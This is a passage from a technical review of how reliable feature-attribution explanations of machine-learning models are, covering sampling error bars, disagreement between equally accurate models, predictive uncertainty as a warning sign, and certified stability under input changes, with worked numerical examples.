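Here φ holds the feature weights, and π(z) is the importance of copy z. In BayesLIME, π(z) falls with distance from the original input. In BayesSHAP, π(z) is the weighting that produces Shapley values. Dividing by π(z) allows larger errors on less important copies. The prior, or starting assumption, for φ is N(0, σ²I), where I is the identity matrix, and the prior for σ² is deliberately vague.

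Now put N copies in the rows of a matrix Z, their importances on the diagonal of a matrix W, and the target model's outputs in a vector y. Given σ², the updated distribution of the feature weights, called the posterior, is

φ ~ N(φ̂, σ²V), where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀWy.

The centre φ̂ is what LIME or Kernel SHAP would have returned for the same copies. The posterior adds a spread, which depends on V and σ². V shrinks as the number of copies grows, and the estimate of σ² depends mainly on how badly the linear model fits. Repeated draws from the posterior give each feature a 95% credible interval, a range that contains its weight with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

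Slack and colleagues also estimate how many more copies the user needs. Suppose S initial copies have an average importance of π̄ and an average weighted squared error of s². Reaching a margin of ±h at the 95% level takes about

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (h/1.96)²) − S

more copies. The 4 arises because each part of the input is present in a random half of the copies. With s² = 0.05, π̄ = 0.5, h = 0.05 and S = 200, the user needs about 415 more, for a total of 615. Halving the margin would quadruple the total.

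For images of a handwritten 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 copies at the loosest margin Slack and colleagues tried, and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say LIME usually uses 1,000 to 10,000 copies. Any fixed number in that range would be more than some images need and too few for others.

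Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the value that the same method gave with 10,000. For 95% intervals, coverage ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset or type of image. Coverage was lowest for records of criminal defendants, where the intervals missed the reference value 12% of the time instead of 5%. The intervals therefore captured sampling error reasonably well, but the test couldn't have detected any other kind of error, because the reference values came from the same method.

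A stronger prior can also narrow an interval without adding any information about the target model. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) found that the posterior tightened steadily as they strengthened the prior. Slack and colleagues report that strong priors made their intervals poorly calibrated.

Adding an error bar doesn't necessarily make the estimate steadier. Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features between runs of 500 copies each, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. On four tabular datasets, the average agreement was 0.645 to 0.772 for LIME and 0.617 to 0.770 for BayesLIME. Their method, EAGLE, queries the nearby copies that should most reduce the uncertainty in the feature weights, and it raised agreement to between 0.775 and 0.822. But on one dataset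 EAGLE took 8.2 seconds per explanation and LIME took 0.11, so LIME could have processed tens of thousands of copies in the same time. Choosing copies carefully makes most sense when the target model is slow to run.

### Repeated runs on the same decision

People usually read an attribution as a short list of top features. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often sampling noise changes that list. They used five kinds of model and four datasets, two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. For each input, they kept the trained model fixed, ran Kernel SHAP five times with a new background of 100 rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. (They also retrained the models, which generally changed the explanations more than rerunning Kernel SHAP did on the two smaller datasets.)

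These are their results for the top feature, using a neural network designed for tabular data:

| Dataset | Inputs | Pairs of runs with different top features | Inputs on which the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The attributions themselves changed little between runs. In almost every pair of runs, the distance between the two sets of attributions was no greater than the reference level that Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly generated attributions. The ranking probably changed so often on Give Me Some Credit because many of the attributions were small and close together. Even a small error bar can be wider than the gap between the two highest-ranked features.

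The results also help to separate the noise due to the choice of background rows from the noise due to sampling subsets of features. On the three datasets with ten or fewer features, Kernel SHAP had enough queries to use every subset, so the choice of background rows was probably the main source. On Diabetes, the disagreement almost disappeared when the background was the full training set of 313 rows. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. German Credit has 16 features, and Kernel SHAP could use at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. Even with the full training set as background, about 9–13% of pairs from neural networks had different top threes.

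One German Credit applicant had especially unstable explanations, even though the model put the probability of bad credit risk at 94%:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
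| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

One run gave credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another gave savings, checking account and credit history. A lender that took its reasons for refusal from a single run would be choosing them partly by chance. Most applicants' explanations varied much less between runs. For the median applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

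The attribution for existing credits had a median of 0.004 but reached 0.084 in one run. With so few runs and such a lopsided spread, the usual formula for an interval around the average is unreliable. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using the median. The paper applies the method to explanations of slightly noisy inputs, but the method also works for repeated runs. Each run is equally likely to land above or below the median of all possible runs, so five independent runs all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The range of the five runs therefore has about a 94% chance of containing the median, whatever the shape of the distribution.

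### What a sampling interval leaves out

All of these intervals measure noise in the estimate, not whether the user chose the right baseline or neighbourhood, or whether the estimated quantity is the one the reader wants.

A choice of background can even make the runs agree more closely while moving them away from the intended answer. Hwang and colleagues replaced the sampled rows with 100 cluster centres that summarise the training data, and the runs became much more consistent. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had a different top three features from the explanation computed with the full training data, compared with 6% for randomly drawn rows. The cluster centres change v(S), so the runs agree on the Shapley values for a different comparison group. An interval based on their spread would be narrow but centred on the wrong value for anyone who wanted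 a comparison with the training data.

LIME's neighbourhood can have the same effect. Suppose f(x) = |x| and the user wants to explain the output at x = 0.5. Copies drawn evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 give a slope of 1. Copies drawn evenly between −1.5 and 2.5 include the bend at zero and give a slope of about 0.37. With enough copies, the interval around each slope shrinks to almost nothing and excludes the other slope.

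Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their linear approximation may not capture a highly non-linear model. BayesLIME separately measures the error in the line's fit, and this error doesn't vanish with more copies. Here, the measure would show a poor fit in the wide neighbourhood but a perfect fit in the narrow one, even if the user wanted to know about larger changes in x.

Attributions also depend on how absent features are filled in. Goldwasser and Hooker note that software usually fills them in without regard to the features that are present, while some researchers prefer values consistent with those features. Suppose the model simply outputs a, and b is always an exact copy of a in the data. Both equal 1 for this input and average 0 overall. If the filled-in values ignore the link between a and b, the attributions are 1 for a and 0 for b. If they preserve it, both attributions are 0.5,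 because b alone is enough to work out a. Both calculations are exact, so neither has an error bar. Someone checking whether the model uses b directly needs the first calculation, because the 0.5 from the second would wrongly suggest that it does.

### Methods with no spread

Plain gradients and integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so every run gives the same numbers and the error bar has zero width. The same is true of a network trained to predict Shapley values in one step. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable too, but the result still depends on one arbitrary set of perturbed copies of the input.

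Zero spread across repeated runs shows only that a method contains no randomness. In the earlier example of a network whose output levels off, the plain gradient gives the only input no credit on every run. Hill and colleagues combine estimation error and the complexity of the decision boundary in one uncertainty estimate. For a deterministic explainer, only the boundary term remains.

Gan and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which researchers gradually randomised a network's weights. Many explanation methods kept highlighting the edges of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. A map like that can be identical on every run and still contain almost no information about the network.

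## Disagreement between models and the model's own uncertainty

A deterministic explainer gives the same output on every run, so rerunning it can't reveal that the output is unreliable. Researchers can instead check how well the explanations of several equally accurate models agree, or how uncertain the target model is about its prediction. The target model's uncertainty takes little compute to measure, and researchers use it as a warning that the explanation may be poor.

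### Same prediction, different reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares the Shapley values of models that agree on the prediction. It covers 24 tabular datasets and five kinds of model, four based on decision trees and one linear (logistic regression). It compares the models' feature rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite orders. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one.

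Such differences can matter to an auditor. For 200 people in an income dataset, logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree model, made the same predictions, but their top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age, so only the logistic regression list would prompt an auditor to check for sex discrimination.

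The paper attributes the gap to interactions between features. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, but in a tree model it can also depend on the other features. Part of the gap may instead come from the calculation, because the study used different Shapley algorithms for trees and the linear model. When the study used LIME for every model, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, which the paper attributes to LIME's linear approximation.

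The Explanation Reliability Score turns this agreement into a number for one input. For k models that make the same prediction, it is the average rank correlation over all pairs:

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σ ρ(φᵢ, φⱼ), summed over pairs i < j,

where φᵢ is the attribution from model i. The table below ranks six features for a criminal defendant whom three models all label high risk. The first two rankings follow an example in the paper, and the third is invented.

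| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Race | 6 | 5 | 6 |

For six features, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/210, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. XGBoost and logistic regression have D = 12 and a correlation of 0.66. (The paper gives 0.30 for this pair, which doesn't follow from the attributions it lists.) The neural network has D = 8 with each of the other two models, so both of those correlations are 0.77. The score is therefore (0.66 + 0.77 + 0.77)/3 = 0.73.

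This score is above 0.7, the level at which the paper says an explanation can be reported with confidence. Yet prior convictions rank as the main reason for XGBoost, while age ranks first for the other two models. Because the score averages over the whole ranking, agreement on minor features can hide disagreement about the main reason, which is the one a defendant would be told.

To test the score, the study computed it from four models and checked whether the held-out fifth agreed. When the score was above 0.7, the explanation had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with the held-out model. When it was below 0.5, the chance was 34.1%, barely better than random. Only about a quarter of inputs scored above 0.7, and the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test. Four of the five models were built from trees, so the held-out model was usually similar to most of the others. The test is therefore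 weaker evidence about whether an explanation would hold for a very different kind of model.

### Ranges of plausible explanations

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives a range for the explanation instead of a score. The range should have a 95% chance of containing the explanation you would get from the best possible model of a chosen type. Nobody has that model, but if the type is flexible enough, the model's explanation describes the process that generated the data.

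Researchers have proposed three ways to build a range of values for an explanation, including a frequentist and a Bayesian method. The frequentist method considers every model whose training loss is within a certain margin of the lowest, and reports the smallest and largest explanation values among them. The Bayesian method starts with a prior over models, updates it on the data, samples models from the updated distribution, and reports the middle 95% of their explanation values.

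The conformal method needs only the prior. It draws a model from it, uses that model to generate labels for the real inputs, fits a new model to those labels, and compares the two models' explanations. Repeating this many times shows how large the error usually is, which gives an error margin for the explanation of the model fitted to the real data.

Marx and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They also tried refitting the model 100 times and using the spread of the results.

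| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

Refitting failed because the models shared a bias. In one example, only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome, but the refitted models agreed closely with one another and all underestimated its importance. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so tends to spread weight across correlated features. A high Explanation Reliability Score among several similar tree models could be misleading in the same way.

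The Bayesian range depends heavily on the prior. When the true weights averaged 1 but the prior mean was 0, its coverage fell to 75%. Conformal coverage rose to 99% in that test, although its guarantee also assumes a correct prior.

More data can narrow these ranges. For neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the uncertainty fell as the training set grew and was negligible at 10,000 images. But more data only reduces uncertainty about the best explanation within one type of model. If the true process contains an interaction, a linear model can't represent it however much data there is, so its explanations may never match those of a tree model.

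### Ensembles and dropout

The usual way to get several neural networks is to train an ensemble from different random starting weights. Dropout takes less compute. It switches off random units, so each pass through the network uses a slightly different version of it. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, compute an attribution for each version and report the mean, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They treat a high coefficient as a sign that a feature's importance is uncertain.

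The standard deviation alone is a poor guide to an attribution's reliability. In deletion tests on small photographs, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro removed pixels in order of their mean attribution and then in order of their standard deviation. For an ensemble explained with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that ignores negative signals, the area under the deletion curve averaged 0.55 over the ten classes when ordered by mean and 0.54 when ordered by standard deviation. The pixels with the most variable attributions mattered about as much as those with the largest. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean accounts for this, but the ratio can become huge for a feature whose mean is near zero.

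A large spread in importance scores does not always change the conclusion. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, in *REPEAT*, give the example of two pixels with scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2, where anything above 2 counts as important. The second score is much less precise, but both pixels are clearly important. Their method repeats a randomised explanation, sets a threshold each time and estimates the probability p that a pixel is important. The uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is zero when every run agrees and highest when p is one half.

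Wickstrøm and colleagues apply this to repeated explanations of a single network. They point out that an ensemble isn't directly suited to producing these, because its members are different networks, and that dropout requires the network to have dropout layers.

### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Whether disagreement between models counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Marx and colleagues distinguish scientific inquiry, such as studying how global temperature depends on carbon dioxide emissions, from model auditing, such as studying how a particular climate model depends on them. If equally good models have different explanations, the data don't settle the scientific question, and a researcher shouldn't present one model's explanation as a discovery. The auditing question may still have a clear answer because it concerns only one model.

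The earlier example, in which feature b is always an exact copy of a, shows the difference. Suppose one model outputs a and another outputs b, so their predictions are identical on all the data. If the Shapley calculation fills in absent features independently, the attributions for a and b are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The rank correlation is −1, so the Explanation Reliability Score is the lowest possible, yet each attribution is exactly right about its own model. If b stood in for an applicant's ethnicity, an auditor would need to know which model the lender had deployed, and would be wrong to discard the explanation because of its low score.

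Agreement between models doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. The edge-highlighting maps described earlier would look much the same for every member of an ensemble. The low spread that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found for guided backpropagation is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are right.

The 89.2% figure has the same limitation, because it measures whether another model would give a similar explanation. For an auditor, a low score mainly means that the institution could have used a different model, made the same decision, and given different reasons.

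### Predictive uncertainty as a proxy

Unlike disagreement between models, the target model's own uncertainty is a property of the model under audit. Mikriukov and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data rather than from noise in the data. They suggest that where this uncertainty is high, the decision boundary is poorly determined, which makes explanations unstable and unfaithful. An overseer could skip those explanations or use an explainer that needs more compute.

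The model's own uncertainty is appealing because it takes little compute to estimate. In a random forest, it is the variance of the trees' predicted probabilities, which requires almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. For a neural network, 50 passes with dropout take about 1% as much compute as a LIME explanation with 5,000 samples, and the user can run them before deciding whether to explain the prediction.

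In the main test, Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to 500 inputs from each of three datasets and explained a random forest's predictions with Shapley values. They called an explanation stable if the feature rankings before and after the noise had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7. Kendall correlation is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The table shows the share of stable explanations at different answer rates when the most uncertain cases are rejected first. The figures for all cases are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

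| Dataset | All cases | Least uncertain 50% | Least uncertain 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 65% | 73.5% | 93% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 100% |

On the beans and rice datasets, rejecting half the cases removed almost every unstable explanation. On the wine dataset, more than a quarter of the accepted explanations were still unstable, although a perfect ranking would have left none. The forest had similar uncertainty for most wines, so its uncertainty did not separate them well. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that subjective quality ratings made the data noisy.

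This test probably overstates how well the proxy works. It pooled ten noise levels and measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs, so the gate could partly have been separating very noisy inputs from slightly noisy ones. A second test avoided this problem by measuring uncertainty on the clean inputs and comparing stability at fixed noise levels. The most uncertain third of inputs still had clearly the least stable explanations on all three datasets, which is better evidence that the proxy works for individual inputs.

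The study also reports correlations as strong as −1.0 between uncertainty and stability, but it calculates them from averages at a few noise levels. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions as noise increases would have a correlation of −1.0, even if uncertainty didn't predict which explanations were unstable at a given noise level.

Model uncertainty can also fail as a proxy for explanation stability when the model or explainer changes. For LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine data, rejecting the most uncertain 70% of cases slightly reduced average stability, from 0.747 to 0.722. For two boosted tree models, the researchers had to use the uncertainty of a separate random forest, and they warn that this may be unreliable where the forest's decision boundaries differ from the boosted model's.

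### Does low uncertainty mean a faithful explanation?

Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the top features of each explanation with typical values and measured the squared change in the log odds. The predictions with the lowest uncertainty changed most, which they took to mean that the explanations of those predictions had found the features that mattered.

Replacing the top-ranked feature can change a model's output more for one input than for another even if both explanations are perfect. Suppose a model's log odds are 2a + b and the typical value of both features is zero. One input has a = 2 and b = 1, so its log odds are 5. Another has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so its log odds are 0.5. Feature a is correctly ranked first for both. Replacing a with its typical value changes the log odds by 4 for the first input and 0.4 for the second, so the squared change is 100 times as large for the first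 because it is farther from the decision boundary. If the uncertain inputs were closer to the boundary, as is common, the test would favour the confident ones regardless of faithfulness.

A further experiment added random features to the data and retrained the models. Explanations of uncertain predictions assigned more importance to these features. Those explanations may still have been faithful, because a model can learn to use random features by overfitting, and an auditor would want an explanation to show that.

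*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also proposes rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, because an explanation describes the model, and the model is less relevant where it had little training data. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the world from the explanation, but someone investigating a strange decision may need an explanation precisely because the model had little data. When the uncertainty comes from overlapping classes instead, Zhu and colleagues prefer a counterfactual explanation, which shows a similar case with a different outcome.

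### The shape of the decision boundary

Hill and colleagues sample points on the decision boundary and measure the distance between each pair along the boundary, which is longer when the boundary winds. They treat two inputs as similar if that distance is short between the boundary points near one and those near the other. A Gaussian process, a regression method that also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, predicts the explanation of a new input from the explanations of similar ones.

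With one explained neighbour, and similarity scaled so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the uncertainty is

1 − s²/(1 + σ²),

where s is the similarity to the neighbour and σ² is the explainer's sampling variance. If s = 0.9 and there is no sampling noise, the uncertainty is 0.19. A more winding boundary that lowers s to 0.5 raises it to 0.75. Keeping s at 0.9 but adding a sampling variance of 0.2 raises it to 0.33.

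Hill and colleagues tested the method by penalising complexity to make models simpler. On German Credit, the method's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while the uncertainty from BayesSHAP hardly changed. On a dataset of small colour photographs, the method's average fell only from 0.029 to 0.028. The test shows that the estimate usually responds to model complexity, as they intended, but it does not show that explanations with high uncertainty are more often wrong.

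### Uncertainty and plausibility in noisy text

Evidence from language models is less favourable to the proxy. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) trained five models, including BERT and GPT-2, on three classification datasets. They corrupted up to 95% of the words in each test text with seven kinds of noise, including typos, synonyms and masked words. They compared attributions from four gradient methods with the words human annotators marked as important, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

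If uncertainty were a sign of poor explanations, it would correlate negatively with plausibility. The table gives the range of rank correlations across models, gradient methods and two uncertainty measures, for texts the models classified correctly.

| Dataset | Original texts | Including noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
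| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

For the tweets and hate speech, explanations were more plausible when the model was less certain. Rejecting uncertain cases would therefore have tended to discard the more plausible explanations. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on messy social media text become better at finding the important words when they are uncertain. The plausibility measure may also have contributed to this result, because it gives higher scores by chance when annotators mark a larger share of the words. The film reviews fit the expected pattern better, but only 62 of them had annotations.

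These results don't contradict the finding that uncertainty predicts stability on beans and rice, since an explanation can be stable and implausible.

A model's uncertainty can also fail to rise on unfamiliar inputs. When Marjanović and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking digits in the film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell steeply, while both measures of its uncertainty rose little or not at all. A filter that rejects inputs with high uncertainty would have let many of these reviews through.

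## Stability under small changes, and certificates for it

Researchers use the word stability for two properties. In one sense, an explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. The tests on wine, beans and rice measured this property. In the other sense, an explanation is stable if the model's prediction stays the same when someone reveals more of the input in addition to the features the explanation selected. An overseer can estimate both properties for a single explanation without labels, but neither is the same as faithfulness.

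### How much an explanation changes with the input

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for a tiny change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter its saliency map as much as possible. The altered photograph looks almost identical to the original, and the classifier's probability for the breed fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two saliency maps are very different.

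Their measure is the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x,

where e(x) is the explanation of input x. This is a local version of a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Categories such as marital status can't change by a small amount, so for those the maximum runs over similar records in the dataset. No value of L is good or bad in itself, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola only use it to compare methods.

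LIME and similar methods have been found less stable than gradient methods, but some of the difference may be sampling noise. If each run of an explainer has a standard error of 0.04, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.057. Dividing 0.057 by an input distance of 0.01 gives a ratio of 5.7, and dividing it by 0.001 gives 57, even if the exact attributions for the two inputs are identical. The explainer should therefore be rerun on the unchanged input to measure this noise before the ratio is used on a sampled explanation.

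Using the ratio also assumes that the model treats the two inputs alike. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) show a small network that puts a group of nearby points in the same class, although its internal activations for some of them resemble those of the other class. They argue that explanations should differ where the model's behaviour does. Their relative stability metrics therefore divide the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the model's internal activations, or the change in its raw output. Each metric is the largest such ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted class.

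An explanation might change by 50% when the input changes by 1%, a ratio of 50. If the internal activations changed by 40%, the ratio of explanation change to activation change is only 1.25, and most of the change in the explanation may be legitimate. Percentages can mislead when values are small, since an attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100% even though both values are negligible.

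Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explainers on records of borrowers, defendants and incomes, and none was completely stable. Instability comes partly from the model being explained. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that explanations tend to vary smoothly near an input when the model's output does.

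### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, replace the worst case with an average. They apply small, ordinary changes and measure the average distance Δ between the original explanation and the new ones. The Explanation Reliability Index is

ERI(x) = 1/(1 + Δ(x)),

so an explanation that never changes scores 1. Different versions of the index add noise to the input, duplicate a feature, shift the data distribution, compare successive versions of the model during training, or compare neighbouring moments in a time series. The noise version is the easiest to apply to a single explanation, because it needs only the input, the model and the explainer.

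The score depends on the units of the attributions. With ordinary Euclidean distance, a Δ of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8. Multiplying every attribution by ten raises Δ to 2.5 and lowers the score to 0.29, although the features keep the same order. Sengupta and colleagues report that explainers kept similar rankings with other distances, but a fixed threshold such as 0.8 would mean something different for each explainer.

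Some of the published results should be read with caution. MCIR, the best-scoring explainer, has a Δ of zero by construction, so its perfect score isn't an experimental finding. On all three time-series datasets, random attributions drifted less from one moment to the next than integrated gradients did (0.004 against 0.024 on brain recordings, for example), although the paper describes random explanations as extremely unstable. One reported Δ is negative, which is impossible for an average distance.

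On small photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.99 for stability under noise, but the maps mostly highlighted edges. A deletion test suggested that they favoured edges and textures over more meaningful features.

### Stability by averaging

An explainer can become more stable without becoming more faithful. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. It was the most stable method in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues that took the model's behaviour into account. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast this average can change between nearby inputs. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves that limit.

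The function |x| from the section on error bars shows the drawback of smoothing. Its slope is 1 at x = 0.1 and −1 at x = −0.1. With noise of standard deviation 1, SmoothGrad gives about 0.08 and −0.08. These two explanations are nearly the same, but neither is close to the slope at its own input. They describe the average slope over a wide neighbourhood, which only some users want.

The median method of Gan and colleagues also uses noisy copies. In their tests, it made explanations much more stable and hardly changed deletion and insertion scores on the original input. It also recovered a plausible map from an image that an attacker had invisibly altered to produce a false map. The method assumes that the model responds similarly to all the noisy copies.

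In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels. They simplify a saliency map so that each pixel is either important or not, smooth it with noise, and guarantee that a pixel keeps its label under any change to the image up to a given size. The guarantee applies to the simplified, smoothed map, not the original.

### Multiplicative smoothing

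The other kind of stability concerns explanations that select some features and leave out the rest. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) used Shapley values to select a quarter of a goldfish photograph. An image classifier shown only that quarter still predicted "goldfish", but it predicted "axolotl" when they revealed one more patch.

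Xue and colleagues call a selection stable if adding any set of unselected features leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking every set is infeasible. If an explanation selects 16 of an image's 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ possible additions, or about 281 trillion. They therefore limit the guarantee to additions of at most r features, and call this incremental stability. A companion guarantee, decremental stability, covers the removal of up to r unselected features from the full input.

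To get either guarantee, they change the classifier. Multiplicative smoothing makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, hides it otherwise, and averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. (With masks that follow a coordinated pattern, 64 copies are enough to compute the average exactly.)

Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. In each of those, the probability of a class can change by at most 1, so its average changes by at most λ. The leading class might lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, which narrows the gap between them by 2λ. The prediction therefore can't change until the number of added features exceeds

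r = (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes when the classifier sees only the selected features. If the gap is 0.6 and λ is ¼, then r is 1.2 and the guarantee covers one added feature. With the same gap and λ = ⅛, it covers two. Because the gap can't exceed 1, a λ above ½ can't guarantee anything.

A useful guarantee therefore requires the classifier to work from copies of the input with most features hidden. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50, an older kind of image network. Vision Transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost less accuracy, and Xue and colleagues suspect that the architecture of these two models makes them more resilient to hidden features.

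The guarantee is also very cautious. At λ = ⅛, it can cover additions of at most four of the 64 patches. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, they often found none until the additions covered as much as half the image. Their search may have missed smaller ones, so the true limit is probably in between.

### Soft stability and its certificate

Jin and colleagues keep the original classifier and ask how often the prediction survives instead of whether it always does. If S is the set of selected features and S′ is S plus up to r others, drawn uniformly from all such sets, the stability rate described earlier is

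τᵣ = Pr[f(x showing only S′) = f(x showing only S)],

where f gives the predicted class. To draw S′, their algorithm picks how many features to add, in proportion to the number of sets of each size, and then picks that many hidden features at random.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of draws that puts the share of unchanged predictions within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ:

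N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 draws are enough. If the prediction stays the same in 141 of them, the estimate is 0.94, and the overseer can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 0.84. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the input or the type of model, but it grows quickly with precision. An error of 0.01 would take about 15,000 draws.

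Jin and colleagues also offer a test that takes less computation and passes only if every draw leaves the prediction unchanged. After 22 such draws, the overseer can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the possible additions change the prediction. They describe this as certifying hard stability, where no addition changes the prediction, but the test still allows rare exceptions.

An explanation can have a high stability rate even when revealing a single patch overturns the prediction. Suppose an image has 196 patches, the explanation selects 49, and one of the unselected patches changes the prediction whenever it is revealed. There are 10,879 ways to add up to two patches, and 147 of them include that patch, so the stability rate is 98.6%. The 150 draws would all miss that patch about 13% of the time. An attacker who controls part of the input, or an overseer worried about a hidden trigger,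 needs to know the worst case rather than the rate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are not designed for adversaries.

They tested the algorithm on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets, always selecting the top quarter of features. On images, LIME and Shapley values had higher stability rates than gradient methods, and all of them beat random selections. The sampled certificates also remained informative when far more features were added than multiplicative smoothing could cover. On RoBERTa, the rates barely differed between explainers, so a high rate for a text explanation may reveal little about the explainer that produced it.

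The formula compares S′ with S and leaves out the prediction on the full input. As the section on grading described, classifiers often assign a confident class to an image made only of filler. If an explanation selects a patch of empty sky, the classifier might therefore assign the filler's class and keep assigning it as more sky is revealed. The explanation would then have a high stability rate for a prediction other than the one it was meant to explain. An overseer should first check that the selected features alone reproduce the original prediction.

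### The cost of mild smoothing

Jin and colleagues' certificate doesn't require smoothing, but they found that mild smoothing (λ of at least ½) generally raised the stability rate. They also prove that smoothing improves a certain lower bound on the rate from 1 − Q to 1 − λQ, so a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8 at λ = ½. This assumes the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, but smoothing can bring the top two classes closer together.

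Accuracy falls because each copy lacks some of the evidence. At λ = ½, a copy of the full image shows half of its patches on average. If the input contains only the 49 patches an explanation selected, a copy shows about 25 of the original 196. Jin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small under mild smoothing and much larger at λ = ¼. Vision Transformer and RoBERTa again lost accuracy more gradually than the older image networks. Jin and colleagues think this is because training for these two models involves hiding parts of the input.

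Smoothing also takes more computation. Jin and colleagues averaged over 32 copies when they measured its effect on stability. With that many copies, a certificate with 150 draws takes 4,800 runs of the classifier instead of 150. The result also describes the smoothed classifier, which is a different target model unless the developer deploys it.

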